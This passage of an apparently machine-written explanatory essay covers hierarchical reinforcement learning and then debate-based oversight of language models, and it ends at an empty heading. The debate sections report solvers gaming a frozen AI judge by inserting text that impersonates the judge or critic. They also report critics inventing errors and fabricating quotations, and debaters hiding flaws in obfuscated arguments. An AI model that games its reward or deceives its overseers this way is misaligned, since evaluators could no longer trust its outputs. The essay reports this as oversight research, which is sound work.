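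Vezhnevets and colleagues derived the manager's update by treating the manager as if it directly chose where the system would be c steps later. The update is a true policy gradient if the probability of the system moving in a given direction is proportional to e raised to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the goal. The worker's reward pushes its behaviour toward this distribution, so the approximation should improve as the worker learns. As with the GAN theorem, one component has a clean objective only if the other has already learned its task.

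The method did well on Atari games that require long-term planning. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and traps are deadly, it solved the first room within 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. A network of similar size without a manager needed over 300 million steps to score 400, and its score stayed there until about 900 million. On Frostbite, the best version with a manager outscored the rest by a factor of seven. The network without a manager did better on Alien, Seaquest and Breakout, probably because quick reactions matter more than planning in the last two.

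The learned goals had recognizable meanings. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, two matched the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had specified as goals by hand. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded goals and fed each one to the worker continuously. The submarine then stayed in a particular area or kept to a particular manoeuvre, and one goal made it swim up for air.

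### When following the goal lowers the reward

Suppose the manager sets the goal "east", but a hazard to the east gives a reward of −0.3. The worker can go east, avoid the hazard by taking a detour 60 degrees off course, or go north to pick up a coin worth 0.1. The last three columns of the table show the worker's total reward for different values of α.

| Action | Environment's reward | Reward for following the goal | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
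|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, into the hazard | −0.3 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Detour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| North, to the coin | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under Dayan and Hinton's rule, the worker receives full reward for entering the hazard. With a mixture, it still enters the hazard when α is above 0.6. Between 0.2 and 0.6 it takes the detour, and below 0.2 it ignores the goal and collects the coin.

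A low α protects the system from bad goals, but it also makes the worker less likely to follow good goals whose rewards come later. It can also hide the manager's mistakes. If the worker goes east, the manager registers that its order led to a loss of 0.3. If the worker takes the detour, a manager that keeps a value for each order records "east" as harmless. The update in FeUdal Networks partly avoids this problem because it credits the direction the system travelled rather than the one the manager set.

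No value of α was best on every game. Scores tended to rise with α on Gravitar and Amidar, while on others the best value was below 1. A version that rewarded the worker only for following goals did worse than the mixture.

### Training the goal through the worker

The whole network is differentiable, so it could also learn end to end from the environment's reward alone, with gradients passing from the worker's actions back into the goal. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried this with the same architecture and described the result as significantly worse than the full method, though they published the scores only as learning curves.

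The end-to-end version also dropped the reward for following goals, so the comparison changes two things at once. Another variant trained the manager with an ordinary policy gradient, treating the goal as an action with random noise added. It also did significantly worse than the full method, so the manager's special update seems to matter. The version whose worker learned only from the reward for following goals came closest to the full method, and did better than the end-to-end version, which trained only on the environment's reward.

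Vezhnevets and colleagues had predicted that end-to-end training would make the manager's goals meaningless. A model with two numbers shows how this can happen. The manager asks for a distance g and the worker covers a fraction k of it, so the system moves a distance of k·g. The best distance is 1, and the manager's loss is (kg − 1)²/2. We can compare three possible losses for the worker.

If the worker has the same loss as the manager, that loss is a potential function and the pair has one objective. But any g and k whose product is 1 are equally good. The manager's request could be 10 with a worker that moves a tenth as far as requested, or −1 with a worker that always moves in the opposite direction. An observer can therefore no longer tell from the request how far the system will move.

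If the worker's loss is (kg − g)²/2, it depends only on how closely the worker follows the request. The best solution is now g = 1 and k = 1, where the worker's output matches the request. There, the cross terms in the potential test are 1 for the manager and 0 for the worker. The manager's slope depends on the worker's skill, but the worker's slope stays at zero when the request changes because the worker already follows requests perfectly. This is the one-way case again, so near the solution the pair has no potential but does not cycle.

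With a mixed loss, (kg − 1)²/2 + α(kg − g)²/2, the only solution that both reaches the target and satisfies the request is again g = 1 and k = 1. Both cross terms equal 1 there, but in general they differ by 2αg(k − 1), so there is no exact potential. The difference shrinks to zero as the worker learns to follow requests. In this model, the mixed loss makes the goals meaningful and nearly gives the manager and worker a common objective.

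Option-critic, which Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known method that trains both levels on one objective. An option is a small policy with a rule for when to stop, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to run next. The method extends the policy gradient theorem to train the options, their stopping rules and the higher-level policy on the environment's reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that options trained this way tend to collapse, so that either one option performs the whole task or the higher-level policy switches options at every step and controls the system directly.

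The environment's reward doesn't determine how a task is divided among options. Suppose a route of two steps east and two steps north earns a reward of 1. A single option can follow the whole route, two options can divide it at the corner, or the higher level can choose a new option at every step, all for the same reward. Designers therefore usually add a penalty, but a simple penalty for switching discourages frequent changes without preventing a single option from taking over. At 0.1 per switch, changing options at every step earns 0.7, dividing the route at the corner earns 0.9, and using a single option earns 1. Designers need a further incentive to keep several options in use.

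On four Atari games, FeUdal Networks scored about the same as option-critic on Seaquest, twice as high on Ms. Pacman, over three times as high on Zaxxon and over twenty times as high on Asterix. This is weak evidence for separate rewards, because FeUdal Networks also used a stronger underlying learning algorithm. The test on the same architecture is more informative, even though it changed two things at once.

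### A worker that keeps changing

Separate rewards leave the manager with an unstable problem, because the result of setting a goal depends on a worker that is still learning. The same goal can lead to failure early in training and success later, even though the environment has not changed.

This matters most when the manager learns from stored experience. Suppose the system starts at position 0 on a line, with a reward of 0.3 at position 2 and a reward of 1 at position 4. Early on, the manager asks ten times for a move of +4, but the unskilled worker only gets to position 1 and earns nothing. Once the worker has improved, the manager asks for +4 twice more and gets the full reward both times. Averaged over all twelve records, asking for +4 appears to be worth only 0.17, less than the 0.3 available for a move of +2. Based on its records, the manager would do better to ask for +2.

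HIRO (Nachum et al., 2018) handles this by relabelling old goals. For each stored record, it looks for the goal that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the recorded actions. In the example, the current worker moves as far as the manager asks, so the new label for the ten early failures is +1. The failures now correctly show that asking for +1 earns nothing, and the two successes show that asking for +4 earns 1. The manager can then learn from old experience as if the current worker had produced it. The correction is only approximate if no goal would make the current worker behave as the old one did.

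FeUdal Networks learn from recent experience, so they need less relabelling, but they have to collect more data because they discard old experience. Another solution is to keep one component fixed while the other trains, as many systems built from language models do.

### Planners and workers built from language models

In *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the manager is a language model that writes a plan for solving a problem, and the worker is a second copy of the model that follows the plan and gives an answer. In the main experiments, the two copies take turns training, and each is frozen while the other learns. The worker receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer not in that format. The manager's reward is the average correctness of the worker's answers, with a penalty of 1 if the plan contains an answer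 in the final format.

Apart from the format terms, both components are trained to raise the same score, so Wan and colleagues analyse them as two blocks of a single agent. If the two are updated in turn and no update lowers the score, training settles at an equilibrium, which, as with Optimas, need not be the best joint result. This guarantee applies to an idealized algorithm, but the experiments used a practical approximation.

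The table compares average test scores, in percent, with those of a single model that either had no further training, learned by reinforcement to answer directly, or learned to write a plan and then an answer.

| Model and task | No further training | Trained to answer | Trained to plan and answer | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 20.05 | 25.45 | 25.58 | 26.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 35.89 | 33.32 | 35.55 | 36.97 |
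| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 50.24 | 50.48 | 50.84 | 53.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging answers | 60.39 | 67.41 | 67.02 | 68.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judging answers | 68.47 | 71.15 | 72.44 | 70.22 |

ReMA has the best average in four of the five rows, but the margins are small. Its lead in mathematics with Qwen comes from two short competition tests, where a single question changes the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points. On the other five tests, it averages 58.8, against 59.3 for the single model trained to answer. On the judging task, ReMA also led with Qwen when the training and test data could share instructions, but it fell behind when Wan and colleagues removed this overlap.

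Sharing a score did not guarantee that the planner would make plans. In one experiment, the planner could break the problem down, rewrite it or leave the plan empty. With 1-billion-parameter models, it soon left every plan empty, apparently to avoid penalties for bad formatting. This resembles option collapse, since one component did all of the work. With 8-billion-parameter models, the planner learned to plan more for harder problems.

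Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the planner for consistency, measured as the share of the worker's answers that matched the most common one. This reward can favor a worse plan. Suppose one plan leads the worker to the same wrong answer in eight of ten attempts and to other wrong answers in the remaining two, while another leads to five correct answers and five wrong ones that all differ. The first plan earns 0.8 and the second 0.5, although only the second produces any correct answers. Under the consistency reward, the planner often put the answer in its plan, and the worker shifted to checking it. A typical checking phrase became 30 times as common in the worker's responses as under the original reward.

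Wan and colleagues also considered which component should lead. If the planner leads and assigns only addition and subtraction, the worker may learn nothing else. They suggest making the worker the leader, so that the planner learns to choose tasks within the worker's abilities. This proposal is theoretical, though earlier results on a related game support it, and their experiments used the alternating method. Dayan and Hinton's workers avoided the problem by learning every task their managers might set, but this meant learning many useless ones.

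In another version of ReMA, the planner and worker exchange several messages, train at the same time, and share all their parameters, differing only in their instructions. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55 to 70 percent. On a set of 133 problems, training was faster with shared parameters than with separate ones. Some settings for the length of the exchange led to endless repetition or empty messages. Since the roles have no parameters of their own, this version is closer to one network with two tasks than to two components.

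### Rewarding a research assistant for good work on a failed task

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, jointly trained a planner and a worker that don't share parameters. The planner breaks a research question into subtasks and writes the final answer, while the worker searches the web and reads pages. Both start from the same 30-billion-parameter model, but they run and learn on separate servers and exchange only rewards and messages, so no gradient can pass between them.

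The planner's reward weights the correctness of the final answer at 0.9 and formatting at 0.1. The worker's reward gives 0.1 to formatting, 0.4 to the correctness of the planner's final answer, and 0.5 to how well the worker carried out its subtask, as judged by another language model. Either component receives no reward if its output format is invalid.

The worker earns 0.6 if it does its subtask perfectly but the planner gets the answer wrong, and 0.5 if it does badly but the planner still gets the answer right. The reward therefore gives slightly more weight to the subtask than to the final answer, which is a mild form of reward hiding. Hong and colleagues explain that with too much weight on the final answer, the worker would lose reward for mistakes made elsewhere, and that with too much weight on the subtask, it could learn to score well with the judge without helping the planner. They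 call the balance crucial but do not test other weights in their ablations.

A correct answer raises the rewards of both the planner and the worker. Apart from the formatting terms, their objectives would be the same after rescaling if the worker were not also rewarded for the judge's score. That score depends on which subtasks the planner sets, but it isn't part of the planner's reward.

Hong and colleagues trained the planner and the worker with a version of GRPO. The planner may call the worker a different number of times in each attempt at a question, so the researchers randomly repeated or dropped some of the worker's records to get eight per attempt. They averaged the worker's rewards over all of its calls for a question, even though some subtasks may be much easier than others.

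Hong and colleagues found that training both components gave better results than training only the planner on three research benchmarks (GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA). They published the results as curves and averaged the benchmark scores over three test runs. A single model that did both jobs had the lowest reward in the training curves, but the two-component system used twice as many processors for training. The benefit of dividing the work is therefore less certain than the benefit of training both components.

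### Freezing one level

Moonshot AI took another approach with its model *Kimi K2.5* (2026), in which an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. Only the orchestrator learns. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, a reference site, the sub-agents are fixed copies from earlier in the model's training, and the orchestrator's training treats their work as observations of the environment. This avoids having to decide which sub-agents deserve credit for a correct answer, and the orchestrator does not have to adapt to sub-agents that are still changing.

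According to Moonshot's Kimi website, even with the sub-agents frozen, orchestrators often fell into "serial collapse", doing everything themselves one step at a time. Moonshot therefore rewarded parallel work early in training and later shifted the emphasis to success on the task. As with option collapse, rewarding only the final result may not be enough to make a system divide up its work, even when doing so would eventually help.

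In the published comparison with a single agent, the swarm of sub-agents raised item-level F1 from 72.8 to 79.0 percent and finished up to 4.5 times faster. Item-level F1 combines the share of required items that a search finds with the share of returned items that are correct. The comparison does not separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of using more agents.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 can direct up to 300 over 4,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that Kimi was the only industrial system in its review whose developer had publicly described training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Code also lets a main agent delegate to sub-agents, but the review found no comparable evidence about how its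 delegation was trained. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce Kimi's training.

*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for medical evidence. Its supervisor learns from both the final outcome and the steps it took, including which sub-agents it called. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the same base model, although the paper also tests a version that trains them.

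Other systems freeze the main agent and train the sub-agent. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes one in which a sub-agent learns to find documents for a frozen language model. The sub-agent's reward is the accuracy of the model's answer with those documents, minus its accuracy with documents from a simple search. The reward is 1 if the model answers correctly only with the sub-agent's documents, and 0 if it would have answered correctly anyway. The sub-agent therefore learns to find what this model lacks, and may get no reward for documents that would help a different model.

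## Two debaters and a fixed judge

In debate, designers train two language models against each other and reward each one for convincing a judge. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and it stays fixed while the debaters learn. Designers hope that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, so that a model trained to win debates also learns to answer correctly. Often a single network plays both debaters. The rewards for its two roles then always add up to the same number, so it is unclear what the training could be improving.

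### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions that people cannot judge unaided. The game has four steps:

1. Two debaters receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
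4. The debaters receive zero-sum rewards based on this decision.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward it. The first debater then says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now needs to know only whether this last point is right, not everything about both places. A debate follows a single line of argument, and each debater has an incentive to steer it toward the other's weakest point.

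The method depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one, but they still have to compete. If the designers rewarded both whenever both seemed honest, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies, since nobody has an independent definition of honesty to check them against.

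### The complexity result and its assumption

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out which problems debate could help a judge settle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater may offer evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With two debaters and two statements, the judge can settle whether some claim survives every possible reply. Each further statement lets the judge settle problems with one more layer of claim and reply.

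The theorem covers debates in which the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. For every problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains all problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially more time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

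Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below about a million, and must also give counts for the two halves of the range that add up to this total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. That half is then split in the same way, and after about 20 rounds a single number is left, which the judge can check is prime or not. The first debater wins exactly when the original total is right, although the judge has only added some numbers and tested one.

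This argument assumes optimal play, which here requires the opponent to know which half contains the error. Against a skilled liar who puts the error in just one half, an opponent that had to guess would pick the correct half every time in only about one in a million debates. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Later proposals, such as prover-estimator debate, try to deal with persuasive arguments that are too complicated to check.

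The theorem also does not show that training will find optimal play. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why training a model against itself should converge on it, and they described a cycle that might occur instead. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

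Their one experiment avoided this problem by using search instead of learned debaters. A small network judged which handwritten digit an image showed from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of images. The two figures are not fully comparable. The judge chose among ten digits in the first case and only two in the second, but the liar won an image if any of the nine false labels worked.

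### Early training results

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training debaters could help a judge. Their debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, and each had to defend an assigned answer to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Training raised the model's win rate against its other versions from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a persuader without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate.

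Refutation seemed to contribute little. The judge was right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent of the time after reading speeches from two persuaders who could not see each other's arguments. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the judge both sides. Because the experimenters assigned the answers, this training could improve the judge's verdicts but not the answers.

### A solver and a critic in one network

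In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate improves the answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model acts as the judge, and its verdicts serve as the reward. This is useful for tasks that no program can score, but the trained model tends to learn how to fool the judge.

In this experiment, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, a solver writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic argues against it. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, with different instructions for each. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen. The judge solves about 67 percent of the validation problems by itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so the judge is then supervising a stronger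 model.

For each problem, the training method picks one of the two roles at random:

1. If it picks the solver, the model writes several solutions and then one critique of each. If it picks the critic, the model writes one solution and then several critiques of it.
2. The judge reads each solution with its critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. It has no access to the hidden reasoning that each role does first.
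3. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of eight votes favour the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
4. The update uses only the text that the chosen role wrote and treats everything before it as fixed.

This training does not use the true answers. Kenton and colleagues used them only to measure accuracy and to train a comparison model directly on correctness.

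Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider avoiding the decline more important than the higher peak. On a task without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

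The evidence for a higher peak is good but weaker than it first appears. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was better, but they note that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It also combines four debate runs, which differed in word limit or instructions, and three runs without a critic. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Part of the delay in reward hacking may therefore reflect slower learning.

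### What happened to the judge

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can make the second kind of judge look reliable. If 75 percent of solutions are correct and a judge approves 90 percent of all solutions at random, it is right 70 percent of the time, but its MCC is 0.

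Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and these tricks did not appear. The solver still took shortcuts, however, and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

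Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws. In debate the judge is fixed, but the solver's reward also depends on the critic, which keeps learning. The critic therefore acts much like a discriminator that serves as a moving reward. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully understand why debate protects the judge.

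Another of their experiments suggests why the protection matters so much. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver that learned from true answers generalized much worse to new problems, but the solver that learned from the judge lost less. Their explanation is that a solver can exploit the same errors in a judge on many problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a solver could learn a trick from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool and then use it on almost any other problem.

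### The critic also learns to fool the judge

These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early experiments without a limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then penalized critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, and training went similarly under each limit. They think debate training will by default produce a critic that fools the judge, unless the rules restrict the players. But a limit can prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

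The critic was instructed by default to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, correct or not. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Instructions never to endorse a solution led to the same behaviour. Some of its criticisms identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem allowed complex numbers.

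The reward also trained the solver to ignore bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, it still reached a similar peak accuracy. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors, because the judge believed them and so training did not discourage this.

In a separate test, they froze the solver and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could therefore often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or hard to change.

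To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its response to under 50 words. Without a critic, the solver now hacked the judge very quickly. A critic slowed this down, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, the solver's accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a critic. Adding a reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

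The debates with the weakened judge were still poor. The critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. The rewards became more accurate even though neither side argued honestly.

### Better answers and a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the judge became less reliable under debate training. Wells's team used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic, on problems from MATH, an easier mathematics dataset. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the solver's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than with true answers.

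Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In a version with four turns, the critic would first agree that a solution seemed correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from a single run of each version.

The solver could improve while the judge got worse because it learns from the differences in reward between its attempts, not from how high the rewards are. Suppose the judge at first approves 90 percent of correct solutions and 50 percent of wrong ones, and a harsher critic lowers them to 30 and 10 percent. If half of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent. A correct solution still gets 0.2 more reward on average than a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions. If the critic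 won every debate, both approval rates would be zero and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, gets no reward for honesty, and has the last word. Kenton and colleagues instead blame the starting conditions, which left little to learn about mathematics because the Qwen model had already nearly mastered the MATH problems and judging the solutions was also easy. They think this led the other team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or fragments of words.

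Both explanations may be partly right, but the DeepMind experiments support the first more than the second. In their basic version, the critic also gained from every rejection and spoke last. Brown-Cohen and Kenton agree that speaking last gives the critic an advantage, because it can adapt its critique to a solution that the solver can no longer change. Without word limits, their critic also dominated the game, even though the problems were hard enough to leave room for learning. The Qwen critic could write several times 150 words, which could explain much of the difference in outcomes.

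### Does the critic need to learn?

Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic together with the solver is essential. In their preliminary experiments, using a frozen critic, so that only the solver learned, worked no better than having no critic and sometimes worked worse.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, got a different result with a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each problem, its researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. They imitated a trained solver by selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest, and a trained critic by selecting the critiques that lowered these scores most. On coding problems, selecting solutions without a critic reduced accuracy, a sign of reward hacking. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference.

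These findings may be compatible. Picking the best of about ten solutions is a much weaker form of optimization than a long training run, and it cannot find a trick that works across many problems. A frozen critic might therefore withstand this selection but not a long training run. Arcadia's researchers raise a similar possibility, and they tested only 28 problems. There is also no detailed write-up of DeepMind's frozen critics, so it is unclear how much the critic's own learning contributes.

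How much a critic helps also depends on its ability relative to the judge's. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested untrained critics with five pairs of models and found a clear benefit in three. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. A frozen critic could lose its advantage during training as the solver's remaining mistakes become harder to find.

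### One network with two opposed rewards

Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights for both debaters so that neither becomes much stronger than the other. They also considered letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which they described as "one agent competing against itself". A stop-gradient on those activations would keep either debater from learning to manipulate the other through them.

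When the two debaters share weights, their total reward is r + (1 − r) = 1 for any parameters, so its gradient is zero. Training on the total would therefore never change the model. The model does change because each debater's reward is applied only to the text that debater wrote.

Write S(x, y) for the expected reward of a solver with parameters x against a critic with parameters y. Let S_x be the slope of S with respect to the solver's parameters and S_y its slope with respect to the critic's. The solver's part of the update follows S_x and holds y fixed. The critic's reward is 1 − S, so its part follows −S_y and holds x fixed. In a shared network both x and y equal θ, and the two parts add up to

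u(θ) = S_x(θ, θ) − S_y(θ, θ)

The gradient of the solver's reward in the shared network is S_x + S_y. The update is S_x − S_y instead, so it doesn't raise the total reward and isn't guaranteed to raise the solver's reward.

*SPIRAL* (2025), which trains a language model against itself in zero-sum games, also uses one set of weights for both players. It subtracts a separate baseline for each role. If a solver wins 75 percent of the time, a shared baseline of 0.5 would add noise by making most of the solver's turns look good and most of the critic's look bad.

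To find out where the update leads, take the simple game

f(x, y) = xᵀAy

where A is a square matrix of fixed numbers and f is the solver's score relative to an even chance. The critic's score is −f. The solver's slope is Ay and the critic's is −Aᵀx, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Setting x = y = θ gives

u(θ) = (A − Aᵀ)θ

The matrix A − Aᵀ is antisymmetric, so the update is pure rotation.

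For example, suppose the network has two parameters, one that affects only its solutions and one that affects only its critiques. Let f = x₁y₂. The update is then (θ₂, −θ₁), and the parameters circle the origin, as in the smallest GAN. This happens within a single network because its two roles rely on different parameters.

We can compare two versions of this network, v and w, by having them play two games and swap roles for the second. Irving and colleagues suggested pairing games in this way to cancel any advantage of speaking first. Version v's margin of victory is v₁w₂ − w₁v₂. The update moves the network in the direction that most improves this margin against a frozen copy of itself. The table shows one trip around the circle.

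| Version | Parameters | Margin over previous version | Margin over first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | – | – |
| After a quarter turn | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| After a half turn | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| After three quarters | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| After a full turn | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Each version beats the one before it, but after a full cycle the network is back where it started. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call this the disc game in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* and show that rock-paper-scissors is a special case.

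In other games the same kind of training has a single objective. Suppose the solver's expected reward is g(x) − h(y), plus a constant, where g measures skill at solving and h measures skill at criticism. The update is then the gradient of g(θ) + h(θ), so training improves the sum of the two skills, even though the two rewards always add up to one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues call such games transitive, because a single rating for each player determines who wins. A player here is a whole set of parameters, such as our network playing both roles. They proved that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which every player's wins and losses balance out.

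The potential test shows that sharing weights makes a common objective possible in more cases but does not guarantee one. Let M be the matrix of cross derivatives of S, whose entries measure how each of the critic's parameters changes the slope of S with respect to each of the solver's parameters. With separate networks, the two components have a potential only if M is zero. With shared weights, the antisymmetric part of the update's derivative matrix is M − Mᵀ, so it is enough for M to be symmetric everywhere.

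A symmetric M can also prevent learning. If f = x₁y₁, then both roles depend on the same parameter, so the solver's step exactly cancels the critic's and the network never changes. Kenton and colleagues warn that the roles in their system may also interfere with each other's learning.

They also looked for cycling by matching solvers and critics from slightly different points in training, up to 5 percent of the run apart. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40 percent of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25 percent. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear signs of cycling. In the disc game, by contrast, each new version would keep beating the last. The result suggests that the transitive part was large early on, perhaps because mathematical skill helps with both solving and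 criticism. They could still have missed a slow cycle, since they compared only nearby points in training.

### Only the solver's first answer goes into use

After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton would keep only the solver's first answer to each question, without the critique or any reply. Irving and colleagues also planned to stop after the answers, although a debater could still privately simulate a debate to strengthen its answer. On this view, debate is mainly a way to produce rewards, and a lying critic does not mean that the method has failed, because success depends on the quality of the answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case for a client, guilty or not.

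GAN developers discard the discriminator after training, but a critic that shares the solver's weights stays in the model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want accurate rewards because they worry that a model rewarded for cheating in training may learn to disregard its users' intentions more generally. That concern applies here because, in some of the DeepMind runs, training rewarded the critic for inventing quotations and errors, and it adjusted the same parameters that produce the solver's answers. Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of those answers but left the effects of debate training on deception to future work. Separate networks would keep what the critic learned out of the finished solver, but they would take twice as much memory.

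## Critics whose claims are checked against an outside standard

When a frozen model judges a debate, the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Two other designs tie the critic's reward to a check that persuasion should not affect. In prover-estimator debate, the check is a person's answer to a simple question. In Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC), it is a reference such as Wikipedia or the output of a program. Both designs still give the components opposed rewards.

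### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When a debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the judge relies on the opponent to point out a false one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this often fails. They ran human debates, many on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

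To defend an answer, the dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contains several false steps, but the debater doesn't know which ones.

For example, RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can argue that it has none by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these subclaims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could factor the number. The opponent can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can make the same reply to a long honest argument. If the judge checks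 a single step, that step will almost always be correct in both cases.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

One solution is to make the debater write out every step, so that the opponent can point to a wrong one and a person can check it. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned in training, and a version in which a person can judge every step may be too long to write.

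### Prover-estimator debate

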